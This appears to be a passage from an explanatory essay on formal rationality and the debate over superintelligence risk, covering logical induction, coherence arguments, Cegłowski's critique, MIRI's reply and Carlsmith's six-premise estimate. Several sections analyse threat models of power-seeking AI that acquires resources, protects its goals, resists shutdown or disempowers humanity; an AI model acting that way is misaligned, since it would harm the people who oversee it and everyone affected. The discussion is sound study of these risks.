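The usual defence of transitivity is the *money pump* argument. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps she has her original drink and is three pence poorer. The other conditions need separate arguments. Muehlhauser passes over them quickly because, he says, the result is so widely accepted.

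### Can a finite mind approximate the ideal?

Goertzel calls these results beautiful mathematics, but he says that only a mind with unlimited computing power could make sure that every route to a conclusion gives the same answer, as Cox requires. Sure-loss arguments have the same weakness. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker can exploit an agent just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't. Only a logically omniscient agent would be safe from every bookmaker. If an agent could not have been expected to notice that A entails B, its loss doesn't show that it reasoned badly.

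Muehlhauser answers that finite beings can approximate the ideal. In his view, science succeeded because it came closer to perfect probabilistic reasoning than faith or tradition did. If he wanted an AI to have the most accurate picture of the world, he would program it with a computable approximation of *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computable hypothesis, starts by favouring the simpler ones, and updates them by Bayes' rule. No computer can carry this out exactly. Goertzel replies that there is no theorem about the best way to reason when computing power is severely limited. To assume that the best way is to use the rules of probability explicitly is, he says, an act of faith. (OpenCog did include probabilistic reasoning, but only as one method among several.)

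Making credences coherent can make them less accurate. A common way to score a credence is to square its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. The table shows the sum of the scores for A and B.

| What is true | A at 0.80, B at 0.50 | Both at 0.65 | Both at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| B but not A | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
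| neither | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.28 |

Moving both credences to 0.65 improves the agent's score whatever is true. Raising B to match A also makes the agent coherent, but its score gets much worse if both claims are false. De Finetti proved that under this scoring rule, for any incoherent credences, some coherent alternative is more accurate in every case. This supports Muehlhauser, since even a finite agent can use the result, though only after it has noticed that A entails B. But coherence alone doesn't rule out raising B to match A. Yudkowsky describes a more general danger, which he calls "The Valley of Bad Rationality". Someone whose mistakes cancel out may do worse after correcting only some of them. He adds that people who choose to be irrational for this reason usually do it badly.

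Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about what would count as a track record. Goertzel had once advised a project on the biases of data analysts. He thought reducing the biases would help, but that changing the workplace culture might help more. Muehlhauser called this a straw man, because if teaching people about biases would make a project go worse, the technically rational choice would be not to teach them.

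That reply protects technical rationality from the objection, but it also makes a track record impossible, because if technical rationality recommends whatever works best, no failure can count against it. In Steinberger's terms, Muehlhauser is defending an evaluation, while Goertzel is asking about directives, such as explicitly calculating probabilities. Goertzel drew nearly this distinction later in the exchange, when he said that someone could overrate technical rationality as an ideal without overrating it as a tactic, or the other way round. Only the tactic can have a track record, and Yudkowsky mentions some evidence about it from Philip Tetlock's research on unusually good forecasters, who often know Bayes' rule but seldom put made-up numbers into it.

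### Logical induction

Four years after the dialogue, Muehlhauser's former institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a theory that supplies part of what Goertzel said was missing. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an agent that has not yet worked out the consequences of its beliefs, and ask what properties its credences should have until it does.

They picture the agent as a stock market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the agent's credence in the sentence. A slow process proves theorems one after another. The traders are strategies, computable in polynomial time, for profiting from bad prices.

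They measure a trader's wealth under every way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far, judging consistency only by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no such trader exploits the market. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares simply paid out when someone found a proof, prices would measure whether a sentence is provable. With the definition of wealth above, even a sentence that nobody can prove or refute can have a sensible probability, and the probabilities of the sentence and its negation still add up to 1.

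To apply the criterion to the earlier bets, suppose there is an endless list of pairs in which A entails B, and a fast program can recognise the pattern. If the market kept pricing A at 0.80 and B at 0.50, a trader could sell A, buy B, and gain at least 0.30 on every pair. The market must therefore eventually stop making this mistake. It doesn't have to get any particular pair right, because a trader who profits only a limited number of times does not count as having exploited it.

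Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can satisfy the criterion, and that many other good properties follow. The agent's credences approach coherence over time. The agent learns patterns among mathematical facts, often long before it could check them. If there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of π, it comes to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent, which is what Talbott thought a sensible person would do. It also learns to trust its future credences more than its present ones.

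They list seventeen properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from such a reasoner, and say their algorithm has the first twelve. No algorithm could have all seventeen. For example, no computable reasoner can both become certain of a true generalisation as it checks more and more of the instances and have credences that become coherent in the limit.

The algorithm sets a market maker against a trading firm. Each day the firm combines the trades of a growing number of traders, giving each a budget so that none can lose too much. The market maker then searches for prices that limit the firm's gain, whichever sentences turn out to be true, to at most 1/2 on day 1, 1/4 on day 2, 1/8 on day 3, and so on. The firm's total gain therefore stays below 1. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

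Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm has to simulate all these traders and search for prices by brute force. It also doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about, as a person with a decision to make has to. Nor can anyone calculate in general how long to wait for a good answer. If a program could calculate, for any provable sentence and any threshold below 1, the day by which the sentence's price would rise above that threshold and stay there, we could use it to find out whether any sentence was provable. We would look for a proof while watching for a price that was still too low after its deadline. One or the other would always turn up, because the price of an unprovable sentence never approaches 1. But logicians have proved that no program can decide for every sentence whether it is provable, so no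 program can calculate these deadlines.

Goertzel's objection now has a partial answer. A version of de Finetti's argument does apply to reasoners that are not omniscient, but those reasoners still need far more computing power than any person or machine has. People can't currently use the theory to calculate how confident to be about superintelligence, but it does give a precise sense in which an agent can reason well while some of its credences conflict.

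### Will advanced AI be coherent?

These theorems also inform predictions about machines. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system able to improve itself will tend to become a rational agent in the economist's sense. If its preferences are circular, it wastes resources by its own standards, like the person who pays to swap drinks. A system that understands its own workings can detect this and has a reason to fix it. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that people should expect a sufficiently capable AI to look coherent to them. If humans could spot a way in which it was defeating its own purposes, the AI, or whatever process had optimised it, could probably have found and removed the problem first.

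Goertzel accepted very little of this. He thought Omohundro's argument worked if many separate AIs competed for resources, since competition would eliminate the wasteful ones, but he doubted this would happen. He also pointed out that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real system might rely largely on other processes and drift away from its original goals. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he compares people who see a superhuman mind as an optimiser to a dog that sees a human as an "eating and mating power". The dog's description is accurate but leaves out most of what humans do.

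Muehlhauser replied that he had never thought the argument depended on competition. He said that intelligent systems make plans instead of following fixed rules, and that a system that plans well will look for ways around obstacles to its goals. This is a reason to expect effective planning, but it doesn't show that all of a system's plans will serve one consistent set of goals.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more precise objection in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He argues that no theorem proves the common claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be open to choosing strategies that are worse by its own standards than others it could have chosen. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences that meet their conditions *can be represented* by expected utility, but they did not prove that an agent who violates the conditions will lose anything.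 That takes a separate argument for each condition, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and a slightly higher salary in Paris would not change that, so it does not see the two jobs as equally good. It holds an offer of the better-paid Paris job. It might swap this for the Rome job, and then swap Rome for the same Paris job at a lower salary. Each swap seems acceptable, but the agent ends up with a job it likes less than the one it started with. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the better-paid Paris job, it refuses the lower-paid one, and its preferences are still incomplete.

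John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that avoiding losses is not enough. An agent with incomplete preferences turns down some swaps it would accept if they were complete. They argue that it can often improve its prospects by committing in advance to accept some of these swaps in exchange for others, and that such commitments fill the gaps in its preferences. Their argument assumes, among other things, that the agent foresees the choices it will face and can bind itself. Thornley still regards incomplete preferences as a promising way to design an AI that does not resist being shut down.

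Rohin Shah had raised another difficulty in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on the whole course of events. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that gives the highest utility to exactly those twitches. To predict that an AI will acquire resources or protect its goals, we have to assume that it cares about something simpler, such as the state of the world in ten years. Defenders can answer that companies build AI systems to achieve results of that kind, which is reasonable to assume but isn't part of any theorem.

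The argument therefore gives some reason to expect capable systems to lose the inconsistencies that most harm their performance, especially when someone trains them to get results. Researchers can partly test how far this goes by measuring how coherent existing language models are. Yudkowsky's own comparison also suggests a weaker claim. Asked whether the brain is a Bayesian engine, he said the question was like asking whether a Honda runs on a Carnot engine, the ideal engine of thermodynamics. Every car obeys the laws that the ideal engine illustrates, but no car contains one. An AI could form accurate beliefs, and so obey Bayes' rule in this sense, without having a single consistent set of goals.

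### Four meanings of "rational"

By March 2012 Muehlhauser and Goertzel were discussing what Goertzel called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that advanced AI is almost certain to kill everyone unless its builders base it on a rigorous theory of how to make it friendly. Goertzel said he had asked several people at the institute for an argument, and they told him that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly. When he replied that nobody proposed to build a random mind, they fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and the stakes were high. Others told him to read Yudkowsky's blog posts, where they said the argument was implicit.

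Muehlhauser sympathised. He said publicly that the idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had already defended three more cautious claims in *Intelligence Explosion*. Goertzel mostly agreed with them, and found it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything we value, which was one of the three.

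Both men wanted a rational approach to superintelligence, but the phrase can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What it requires | How someone can meet it and still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | The conclusion is true if the premises are | A premise is false |
| Calibrated credence | Of the claims given a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent are true | The forecasts are too vague to be useful, or the new case is unlike the old ones |
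| Effective pursuit of goals | The actions are good means to what the agent wants | The agent wants something terrible |
| Openness to criticism | People state their reasons and change their minds when someone finds a fault | Nobody finds the fault |

Technical rationality covers the first and third directly. It covers only part of the second, because coherent credences need not be calibrated. A person who gives every coin a 90 per cent chance of landing heads and a 10 per cent chance of tails is coherent but poorly calibrated. Calibration is also hard to check for superintelligence, because checking it takes a long series of forecasts and superintelligence would arrive only once.

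Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued about the third meaning using the example of a machine whose goal is to turn every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought this goal was stupid and that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with it. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by human standards, and that a machine could be extremely good at achieving it. He was right that nothing in decision theory rules the goal out. But Goertzel was also asking which machines people are likely to build, and decision theory doesn't answer that question.

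Muehlhauser and Goertzel did best by the fourth meaning of "rational". Muehlhauser admitted that a central argument was missing, and Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response". In his closing remarks, Goertzel said that on both sides reason was "far weaker than intuition". He said that staff at the institute felt sure advanced AI would be deadly but could argue only that it might be. He also felt sure that OpenCog would turn out well if its builders raised it properly, though his arguments showed only that this was plausible.

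The dialogue gives little support to Muehlhauser's suspicion that he and Goertzel disagreed mainly about how to reason. Goertzel accepted logic and probability theory, used both in his software, and still thought a well-raised machine would probably be benevolent. Someone can accept every theorem in *The Laws of Thought* and reach either man's view, depending on what they believe about the machines people will build. Goertzel's unusual beliefs about extrasensory perception may be a reason to trust his judgement less, but holding them doesn't violate Bayes' rule.

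Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would "most probably" be destructive, which is a high bar. In Muehlhauser's ice cream example, the daughter will most probably cross the freeway safely, but the 5 per cent chance of her death is still a decisive reason not to send her. By the same reasoning, an argument that OpenCog had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might be enough to stop the project, even though it would probably be safe. But Goertzel's opponents had not given him such a figure or an argument for one. They had said only that the risk was not zero, which is true of almost everything people do, including crossing an empty road.

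## The argument for danger from superintelligence and the people who reject it

Goertzel complained in 2012 that nobody would show him the argument for believing that advanced AI would be deadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made such an argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked Bostrom's argument in a talk to programmers in Zagreb, which he published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). Ten years later, in June 2026, the Boing Boing blog post *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk.

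Cegłowski begins with six premises that he thinks Bostrom's argument needs:

1. Thinking minds exist, since people have them.
2. The brain is an ordinary, though very complicated, arrangement of matter, so with enough knowledge we could reproduce its behaviour in electronics.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law stops intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
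5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics and could redesign itself without years of schooling.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself, and would do so repeatedly.

The six premises Cegłowski lists don't entail disaster, although he says, "If you accept all these premises, what you get is disaster!" All six could be true of a machine that became enormously intelligent and spent its time curing diseases, so a listener who grants only those six can consistently reject the conclusion. The argument also needs a premise about goals, that a machine's values will not match ours unless its builders manage something difficult, and a premise about power, that a far more intelligent machine could get its way against human opposition. Cegłowski brings in both later, when he describes the "paper clip maximizer", an imaginary machine that kills everyone because it can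 use the iron in their blood.

### Cegłowski's objections and MIRI's reply

Cegłowski doesn't grant all six. He gives eleven objections to the argument and eleven more about the people who believe it. In January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted a point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The table gives seven of the objections to the argument.

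| Cegłowski's objection | What it denies | MIRI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can define intelligence, so it may not be a quantity that can keep growing | Minds could be far more intelligent than ours | Some problem-solving abilities are plainly more general than others, whatever we call them |
| Children need years of contact with the world, so a machine may too | An artificial mind would learn at electronic speed | A year of records from Britain's health service holds about 50,000 years of one doctor's experience |
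| Nobody can operate on the part of her own brain that does surgery and so become a better surgeon | A machine could keep improving itself | A program that finds a faster way to calculate can install it and restart |
| The cleverest person he ever met only played computer games | A machine would want to improve itself | Companies profit from systems that solve many problems, not from perfect players of one game |
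| Complex minds probably have complex motives | A machine could care only about paper clips | A corporation can organise complex work around one simple aim, profit |
| Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier | Greater intelligence brings power over others | People are easier to persuade than cats, and a machine with an internet connection could hire them |
| We cannot even build a secure webcam | None of the premises | Designers should aim for systems that stay safe when people make mistakes |

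Cegłowski's objection about the webcam supports Bostrom's argument. If engineers can't build anything right, they are less likely to give a superintelligent machine the right values. Cegłowski presumably means that trying to do so is hopeless, but that would make the danger worse.

The example of the cat is less convincing now that language models have been more persuasive than professional canvassers in experiments. MIRI's example of the corporation is also weak evidence that one mind could be both brilliant and single-minded, because a corporation consists of people who have other motives and must obey laws. But MIRI needs only the weaker claim that such a mind is possible, and Cegłowski jokes about this claim without arguing against it.

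MIRI also corrects his statement of the sixth premise. Bostrom claimed that self-improvement would help with a great many goals, not that every intelligent machine would want to improve itself.

### Self-improvement on the evidence of 2026

The premise that AI will improve itself can mean that AI systems help build better ones, that they can build them without people, or that each improvement makes the next one larger or faster. MIRI uses the strongest version, a feedback loop in which capability doubles over a period closer to weeks than years.

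In 2016 Cegłowski said that the only way to improve a trained neural network at the time was to retrain it on more data. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar objection in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, where he writes that he will worry about fences for a Tyrannosaurus once somebody is close to cloning dinosaurs. He adds that the best coding models struggle to produce anything more advanced than simple demonstrations.

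That last remark is out of date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September the company estimated that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, compared with under 1 per cent in February. Both figures are the company's own, and it used its own models to make the second estimate.

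People are still closely involved in AI research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction. According to Help Net Security, a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

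AI's help with AI research has not yet produced an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, without speeding up. AI's contribution could still be growing if other sources of improvement are running out. The evidence supports the claim that AI helps to build AI, but it doesn't settle whether the process could run without people or whether each improvement would help produce the next in the way Bostrom's argument describes.

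### Inside and outside views

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine that strangers in funny robes come to the front door and say a UFO will visit Earth in two years. A listener who takes the *inside view* judges their claim by the steps of their argument, and after an hour she may find no fault in the argument. If she takes the *outside view*, she judges the claim by who they are and how similar claims have turned out. They live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so she concludes that they belong to a cult.

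He then takes the outside view of people who fear superintelligence. He says they expect a being with the powers of a god, hope it will make them immortal, feel that everyone must act now, and need money. He calls this "Religion 2.0". He also complains that the belief makes rich programmers think they are Batman and distracts them from the surveillance their industry has built.

Only some of this is evidence about superintelligence. Many movements have predicted that the world was about to be transformed, and nearly all were wrong, which is a reason to start by giving the next such prediction a low probability. But the claim that the belief makes programmers insufferable isn't evidence against it, since a true belief could have the same effect.

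The talk opens with an example that counts against the outside view. In 1945 somebody asked whether the first test of an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. This was a prediction of apocalypse by a small group of very clever people, and nothing like it had ever happened. The physicists at Los Alamos took it seriously, calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself, and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

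Cegłowski thinks the physicists could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and well understood, whereas we understand the mind about as well as alchemists understood matter. That explains why nobody can do the same calculation for superintelligence, but it isn't reassuring, because if the physicists had been unable to do theirs, they would have had a reason to postpone the test.

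MIRI accepts that an idea's crankish appearance is some evidence against it, but replies that argument *screens off* this evidence. One piece of evidence screens off another by making it irrelevant. If a reliable thermometer shows that a child's temperature is normal, her flushed cheeks are no longer a reason to think she has a fever. Similarly, someone who has heard a good argument from a person who looks like a crank no longer needs to give much weight to how he looks.

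MIRI's reply compares sceptics to people who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly thought they could fly. Getting that bet right required looking at the engineering. The reply also imagines the plant scientist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Hardly anyone in history could truthfully say this, so people taking the outside view, which judges a claim by the record of similar claims, would have rejected his prediction along with everyone else's. MIRI says a useful argument is more likely to succeed when its conclusion is true than when it is false. It is as easy to mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but only the second clown's sum can be proved to imply 0 = 1.

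The outside view can be used less crudely, as a starting probability that later evidence changes. Someone who met the young Norman Borlaug should have doubted that he would save a billion lives, but less so after seeing the wheat he bred.

MIRI's reply also assumes that the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one. A thermometer that shows a normal temperature for most sick children doesn't make other signs of illness irrelevant. Whether Cegłowski's audience should ignore the funny robes therefore depends on how often bad arguments convince them, and he tells them that he is a bad judge of arguments. In his twenties, he used to listen to a late-night radio programme about the paranormal while driving home, and would pull over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to take him.

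### When conviction is no evidence

Cegłowski took this idea from Scott Alexander. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes a friend who complained that most people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept a valid argument's conclusion even when they dislike it. Alexander agreed for a few hours and then decided that this would be a terrible idea.

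As a young man he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote much of ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks, because each theory convinced him but they could not all be true. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and that he should believe the professors and stop listening to arguments against them.

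Alexander defends this policy with Bayes' rule. If false arguments convince a person as often as true ones, then her being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true, and she should keep the credence she started with. If true arguments convince her only somewhat more often, she should change her credence only slightly.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the strange theories a reader meets are true. True ones convince her 90 per cent of the time, and false ones 60 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 theories, 10 are true, and 9 of these convince her. The other 990 are false, and 594 of these convince her. Of the 603 theories that she finds convincing, only 9 are true:

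0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 0.015

So after hearing a case she can't fault, she should raise her credence from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. An expert who finds false theories convincing only 2 per cent of the time should go from 1 per cent to about 31 per cent after hearing the same case. Both responses are correct, even though the first person's credence barely changes.

The reader thinks that a premise is probably false or that a step doesn't follow, though she can't say which, much as the author in the preface paradox believes that her book contains an error. She no longer assumes that a premise is true just because she can't think of an objection to it. She differs from Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts the premises but declines to draw the conclusion.

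Alexander says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right, although the calculation gives it a 1.5 per cent chance. The difference between zero and 1.5 per cent hardly matters when the subject is the Bronze Age, but it matters a great deal when the conclusion is that everyone may die, since few people would board a plane with a 1.5 per cent chance of crashing.

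But if 1.5 per cent is always enough to require action, anyone can control the reader's life by predicting something terrible enough. In an extreme version of this problem, which philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands a small sum and claims that an unimaginably large good or harm depends on it. Alexander has never heard a coherent argument against giving in, but he has also never met anyone who lives by that conclusion. Cegłowski similarly complains that people who worry about superintelligence multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. His complaint is fair when an argument relies on one chance in a billion, but it doesn't apply to someone who puts the danger at 5 or 10 per cent.

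### What refusal costs

The reader who ignores all strange theories avoids 594 false beliefs but also misses all 10 true ones. Alexander accepts this loss. He says people who never learn to distrust convincing arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, and he thinks this may help explain why so many militant Islamists were engineers. But they are also the only people who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong, and make others consider it.

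A society can reduce the downside if most people ignore strange claims and a few investigate them. Medicine works roughly like this. A doctor who believed every plausible new study would harm her patients, so she waits for further trials and for institutions to review them.

The policy is harder to apply to superintelligence because professors of computer science don't agree about the danger from AI the way professors of ancient history agree about Velikovsky. MIRI could already list Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers among those who took the danger seriously. Someone who follows Alexander's rule will hear from the experts that the question is open, which is not a reason to dismiss the danger. She also can't wait for the equivalent of a large clinical trial if the first clear result might be a disaster.

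In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends refusal on different grounds. He argues that a person can know that an argument is misleading even after she has spent a long time with it, found each step compelling and spotted no flaw. He calls someone closed-minded towards an argument if she would not lower her confidence in those circumstances, and thinks she is often right not to.

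There are easy cases. Suppose that *a* and *b* both equal 1. Then *a*² = *ab*, and subtracting *b*² from both sides gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancel (*a* − *b*), and *a* + *b* = *b*, so 2 = 1, and therefore 1 = 0. A child who can't find the mistake still knows that 1 is not 0. (The mistake is to cancel *a* − *b*, which is zero.)

Fantl extends this to religion, politics and other disputed subjects. He says that an argument that seems flawless to someone is weak evidence if it could easily seem that way to her even when it is misleading. Somebody who knows no statistics, for example, should expect a misleading statistical argument to look fine. She can still know what she knew before hearing it, as long as that knowledge rests on grounds she is better able to judge. Fantl also argues, on moral grounds, that someone who knows an argument is misleading should not offer to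 be moved by it, and in many situations should not pretend to debate it either.

Fantl's defence requires the reader to know already that the conclusion is false, whereas Alexander's requires her to know only that she is easily fooled. It's doubtful that anyone knows this about superintelligence. Anyone can see that machines have never taken over the world, but those who predict the danger agree that it has not happened yet, so the past counts against them only to the extent that they would have expected something different by now.

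Fantl adds that a writer who presents both sides fully gives readers the skill to assess her case, which makes it harder for them to dismiss. On his view, people who fear superintelligence should explain the technical steps patiently and include the best objections, which will work much better than telling listeners that they have already accepted the premises.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, came close to following this advice. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out a six-premise argument about what will happen by 2070. He gave reasons for and against most of the premises and assigned each a probability, assuming that the earlier premises are true.

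| Premise | Credence | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
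| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5 per cent. Any product of this kind is a minimum, so he suggested adding a percentage point or two for cases in which AI systems seize power even though one of the premises is false.

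Carlsmith's argument includes premises missing from Cegłowski's list, about what the machines will aim at and whether they will succeed. It also doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, the premise Cegłowski attacks most. Carlsmith says he is less concerned with it than other writers are, and the catastrophe he describes could come through the gradual spread of many systems. Newport's objection and the example of the surgeon who can't operate on her own brain therefore do little to weaken his argument.

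Carlsmith gives two of his six premises a credence of only 40 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true. So he doesn't accept those two premises or the conclusion in the ordinary sense. He agrees with critics who say the catastrophe will probably not happen, but he still calls the risk "disturbingly substantive".

Small changes in the credences make a large difference to Carlsmith's result. With low estimates for each premise he got about 1 per cent, and with high ones about 40 per cent. He says his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10 per cent. Raising the first and fourth credences to 75 per cent, the second to 85 per cent, and the third and fifth to 50 per cent would be enough to bring the product to about 11 per cent.

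Carlsmith also considered reasons to doubt his own judgment. His story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He tried to account for both facts in his probabilities, but admits this was difficult. Cegłowski uses similar points to argue against taking the subject seriously, while Carlsmith treats them as reasons for a lower probability.

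### Does multiplication mislead?

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he blames what he calls the *multi-stage fallacy*, in which people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme credences and so give each step of an argument a probability near 50 per cent. At 50 per cent each, six steps make the conclusion about 1.6 per cent likely and three make it 12.5 per cent likely, whatever the argument is about.

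His example is a forecast by the journalist Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump about an even chance at each stage, and so about a 2 per cent chance of the nomination, which Trump went on to win. Multiplying the chances was valid, but Silver had not imagined clearly enough what he would believe after Trump survived the early stages. A candidate who survives them has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later stages should be well above a half.

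Carlsmith had warned of this problem in his report, and he had tried a version with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is only weak evidence that his answer did not depend on the number of steps, because he already knew the longer version's result. He also restated the argument as a case for survival, and got 95 per cent.

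Soares objected to Carlsmith's restatement, in which humanity survives if *any* of the steps to catastrophe fails, so moderate credences push up the chance of survival. He could just as easily have written an argument in which humanity survives only if several things all go right. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent will put the chance of survival at 22.5 per cent, and will feel just as moderate as Carlsmith did.

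Carlsmith answered that the result depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three. It might survive with less time, or with a less competent research community if the problem were easy enough. He thinks arguments differ in how many separate things they require. If somebody predicts that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be eaten by a shark while lightning strikes, you should multiply the probabilities. In other cases, a single underlying fact makes several steps likely together, and a good argument should state that fact as a premise.

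The form of the argument explains only a little of the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. For the three-premise version, Soares gives 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which makes catastrophe about 77 per cent likely. For the six-premise version, he gets 69 per cent. Doubling the number of premises lowered his answer by 8 points, whereas replacing Carlsmith's credences with his own raised the six-premise answer by more than 60 points. Carlsmith gave reasons for his moderate credences, and anyone who disagrees has to answer them, even if, as Soares would say, the six-premise form encouraged the moderation. For example, Carlsmith expected that a disaster short of extinction would shock governments into action. Soares expected governments to waste the warning, as he thought they had with COVID-19.

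Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises before he looked at Carlsmith's. In the Alignment Newsletter, he reports getting 3 per cent for the conclusion, and on reflection closer to 4. He and Carlsmith may both be biased towards moderate probabilities, or they may have similar views about AI.

### Forecasters, readers and the public

Soares and Carlsmith still disagreed after a long and friendly exchange. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether such exchanges bring people's views closer together. In the spring of 2023 it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Both groups read and discussed the other side's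 arguments at length. Afterwards, the concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

Neither group had changed its beliefs much. In an article reposted by Ethical Psychology, the journalist Dylan Matthews reasons that if the groups had disagreed only because they lacked information, seeing so much of it would have changed their beliefs more. According to Best of AI's summary of the article, *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), the groups disagreed mainly about the long-term future of AI and about which side bore the burden of proof.

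Bayes' rule shows why the burden of proof matters. To move from 0.12 per cent to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. In the earlier example, the gullible reader's conviction was only one and a half times as likely if a theory was true as if it was false. A sceptic can therefore find an argument fairly good, change her credence by the right amount, and still be far from the credence of the person who gave it. Superforecasters owe their record partly to starting from how often similar events have happened. Nobody knows which past events are similar to the arrival of a superintelligent machine, so it's unclear how much their record should count here.

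The two groups were closer than the figures for 2100 suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some of the sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. They may have accepted much of the argument but rejected its timetable. The study can't show how people in general respond, because it had only 22 participants and the institute chose them for their strong disagreement.

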